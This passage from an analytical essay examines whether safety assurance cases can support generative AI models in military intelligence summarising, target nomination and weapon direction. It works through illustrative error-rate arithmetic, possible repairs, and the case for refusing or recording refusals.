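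Software that detects unfamiliar inputs could help in practice, but Kläs and colleagues question whether it should count in the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs. They do count simple checks whose effect engineers can estimate, such as using GPS to detect that a car has left the country where its makers tested it. An army could likewise block nominations from outside an agreed area, but a position check would not detect that people inside the area had started using new slang.

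Confidence in the whole case also falls with each added claim. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the six claims, confidence that all six are true could be as low as 70 per cent. To keep 95 per cent confidence overall, the assessor may need a little over 99 per cent in each claim. For claim 3, this raises the number of error-free tests needed from 2,995 to about 4,800.

Two competent assessors could still reach different verdicts on the same tree. Adler and Klaes discussed this problem at a workshop with safety experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. They found that existing frameworks define how to assess an assurance case but not when to accept it.

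Checked in order from claim 1, the three uses first fail at different points.

| Use | First claim to fail | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence | 2: nobody controls who relies on a summary | Keep summaries out of target files, and search the originals separately |
| Nominating targets for approval | 3: nobody has bounded the error rate | Narrow the target type, test on the force's own material, and cut the number of nominations |
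| Directing a weapon without approval of each attack | 1: nobody can list the hazards of an inhabited area | Confine the weapon to places without civilians, or confine the model to planning before launch |

### Summarising intelligence

The main hazards of a summary are easy to list. The model may invent a fact, omit one, or attach a true fact to the wrong person. Claim 1 could therefore hold, at least for these errors.

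Claim 2 fails because a sentence from a model's summary can reach a commander with no sign that a model wrote it. An analyst copies the sentence into a report, a targeting officer copies the report into a file, and the commander approves the file. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that errors accumulate in this way through each later phase of the kill chain.

Several readers seem to offer several chances to catch a mistake. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries a day for 100 days, and 20 in every 1,000 contain a serious error, for a total of 2,000 flawed summaries. If one in 20 of these concerns a person or place that the force is considering as a target, there are 100 dangerous errors.

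If the analyst, the targeting officer and the commander each check the original documents, and each independently catches nine errors in ten, then on average one error in 1,000 reaches a strike. If only the analyst checks the originals and the other two read what the analyst wrote, one error in ten does, which is a hundred times as many. These figures are invented for illustration.

Copying can even make an error look better supported. If two analysts use the same summary, the targeting officer receives two reports that agree. An invented fact in that summary would then count as confirmed under a rule that requires two sources.

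A force could repair claim 2 by allowing target files to cite only original documents and having software reject any file that cites a summary. This would expose most invented facts, because the officer would look for the source and not find it. It would not expose omissions. If the model leaves out a report that a building has become a school, every fact in the summary may still be true and every citation correct. To catch such an omission, somebody would have to search the original records for everything about that place before approving an attack, without using the summary as a guide.

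This would turn most errors into delays. In the example, the search must miss no more than one dangerous error in 100. Testers could leave 299 important facts out of the summaries and check whether the search finds them all. No army has published such a test, but an army could run one on old files without putting anyone at risk. The rule would also have to apply in emergencies, when officers are most tempted to rely on the summary alone.

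Under these restrictions, summarising comes closest to an acceptable case. But a force that lets summaries enter target files freely is using the summariser to nominate targets without the safeguards for nomination, and its assurance case should treat the summariser as a nominating system.

### Nominating targets for approval

For a narrow class of target, such as armoured vehicles in one area, analysts could make a good attempt at supporting claims 1 and 2. They could study how the model confuses vehicles, and software could reject nominations outside the area. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield and colleagues, 2021) describes two workshops at which people from the UK Ministry of Defence, its research laboratory Dstl and other countries looked for defeaters. An army could hold similar workshops for its own system.

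The assurance case then fails at claim 3, because nobody has published a test of a generative model on this task with a representative sample. If the model picks out people as targets from their phones and messages, testers also lack reliable answers to score the model's choices against.

Evidence from medicine gives little support for discarding the nominations about which the model is least confident as a way to remove errors. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that almost every model tested was as confident in its dangerous wrong answers as in its correct ones. Even when the models had clean evidence, their confidence in high-risk and unsafe answers stayed above 80 per cent. A filter based on stated confidence would pass many of the errors it was meant to stop.

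Better tests and a narrower task could eventually repair claim 3, but the force can also reduce the number of nominations immediately. If the model makes ten nominations a day instead of 1,000, it makes 1,000 over the campaign instead of 100,000. At an error rate of 20 in 1,000, the protections then have to stop 19 of 20 wrong nominations instead of 1,999 of 2,000.

The protections described earlier might just achieve this. If fixed rules stop a fifth of the errors, 16 remain. If a second model misses 29 to 42 per cent of those, five to seven remain. An approver who misses one in ten of these would let through an average of about half a wrongful strike, with roughly a one in ten chance of two or more. If the approver misses half of these harder errors, the average rises to between two and three and a half, and the case fails again at claim 4.

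Fewer nominations also give approvers time to review each one. Three or four people could read everything behind ten nominations a day, whereas 1,000 a day would take 300 or more people.

This repair has two drawbacks. A force that buys the software to strike faster gives up most of that speed. And a limit of one wrongful strike per campaign allows a rate a hundred times higher over 1,000 nominations than over 100,000, even though the total harm is the same. The official who accepted that limit should decide explicitly whether it still applies to a much smaller campaign.

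### Directing a weapon

The assurance case for a weapon that attacks without further approval has the same problem with error rates, but in an inhabited area it fails earlier. Adler and Klaes note that engineers can hardly foresee every relevant situation in an open environment, so a system may behave as specified and still be unsafe. People in a town may surrender, carry tools that look like weapons, or run towards a wounded neighbour. An officer who reads a nomination may notice a situation that nobody listed, but nobody reviews this weapon's targets, so a gap at claim 1 leads directly to an attack.

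Confining the weapon to an empty stretch of sea or a sealed military site would remove many of these hazards. Claims 1 and 2 might then hold, but claim 4 would need a physical check that rules out civilians, such as confirming that the target is moving faster than any airliner can. With that check in place, conventional software could probably also select the target, so under Adler and Klaes's first rule the developer would have to explain why the weapon needs a generative model.

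An assurance case may be stronger if the model is used only before launch. A commander could give an order in ordinary language for the model to convert into a plan with coordinates, times and a maximum number of attacks. Conventional software would check the plan against fixed limits, and the commander would read it back and confirm it. The weapon would then follow the plan without consulting the model again. Some errors would remain, such as a wrong coordinate that the commander fails to notice, but testers could measure them in advance because each order has a fairly clear correct translation.

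This repair removes the model from the decision to attack, leaving it to the commander and conventional software. If a generative model itself chooses whom to attack in an inhabited area, no available evidence can repair the assurance case.

### Proceeding with an incomplete case

Refusing to use a model can also lead to deaths. Suppose rockets hit a base every night, analysts need six hours to find each launcher, and a model lists likely sites in minutes. If the commander waits for 3,000 test cases, more soldiers may die, and so may civilians if the commander shells a wide area instead of one site.

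This argument has some support in safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues explain that the British principle of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable" lets the responsible person stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Kläs and colleagues add that a warning that often fails to appear may be better than none. This reasoning fits well for a model that flags possible schools on an existing target list, as long as nobody treats the absence of a flag as clearance.

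The argument from human error is also serious. If analysts wrongly nominate 30 targets in 1,000 without a model and ten with one, refusing the model means 20 more wrong nominations per 1,000. An author could then claim only that the model adds no risk to the present process. Lee and colleagues caution that such comparisons often use a baseline that nobody certified. In targeting, the baseline is also mostly unmeasured. In the Pentagon's 2024 figures for image recognition, human analysts did better than Maven. A model could reduce errors, but somebody would have to demonstrate this for the particular task and at the same number of nominations.

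Necessity is a reason to act in one emergency, with a named official, a short time limit and few targets, but it is a poor reason to give a system to millions of users. It also does not remove the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

### Refusing, and recording why

The AI Now Institute sees strong evidence for a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous evidence provides sufficient assurance. The best argument for refusing is that an army can gather much of this evidence without attacking anyone. It can run the model beside its analysts, compare the results and seed errors, while people go on choosing targets as they do now. The army loses the speed it hoped for but still learns how often the model is wrong. If it uses the model before gathering this evidence, the model's errors harm civilians, and nobody can undo a wrongful strike.

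An incomplete case may also do harm. Officers who hear that a system "has a safety case" may check its output less carefully, and a temporary exception can become permanent once a force depends on the tool.

The argument for refusing is stronger for nominating targets at high volume and for directing a weapon among civilians, because the missing evidence concerns the errors that kill people. The argument for proceeding is stronger for restricted summaries and warnings about protected sites, where an error mostly wastes time. The rocket example falls between these cases. A commander might reasonably use the model to decide where to send a drone to look, but require a person to confirm the launcher before anyone fires.

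A refusal is much more useful if the assessor writes down the reasons. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording where a doubt applies, how serious it is, which version of the system it affects, what risk would remain after a repair and what should trigger another look. For a nominating model, the entry might read:

- **Refused claim:** the model errs no more than once in 1,000 nominations of armoured vehicles.
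- **Defeater:** all the test images come from summer exercises, and the operation will take place in winter.
- **Consequence:** the model may mistake snow-covered farm vehicles for armour.
- **Evidence that would reopen the case:** 2,995 correct winter nominations in a row, with confirmed answers.
- **Review:** when those results arrive, or if the model, the area or the enemy's vehicles change.

The supplier then knows what to test, and the next project team doesn't have to rediscover the same gap. If a commander overrules the assessor, the record shows who accepted the risk and what that person knew, and investigators could consult it after a wrongful strike. A legislature could ask, without seeing classified details, how many refusals commanders had overruled.

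The official who decides could also put a "personal understanding statement" on record, as Barrett and colleagues propose. In it, decision-makers show that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the argument for a system, and list what they do not understand. The team devised tests for these abilities but has not yet tried them on anyone. In a test for targeting, the official might have to predict what the approver would see if the model left a school out of a summary.

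Commanders can still use the model despite a refusal, but they are more likely to comply if the force has another way to do the work in the meantime.
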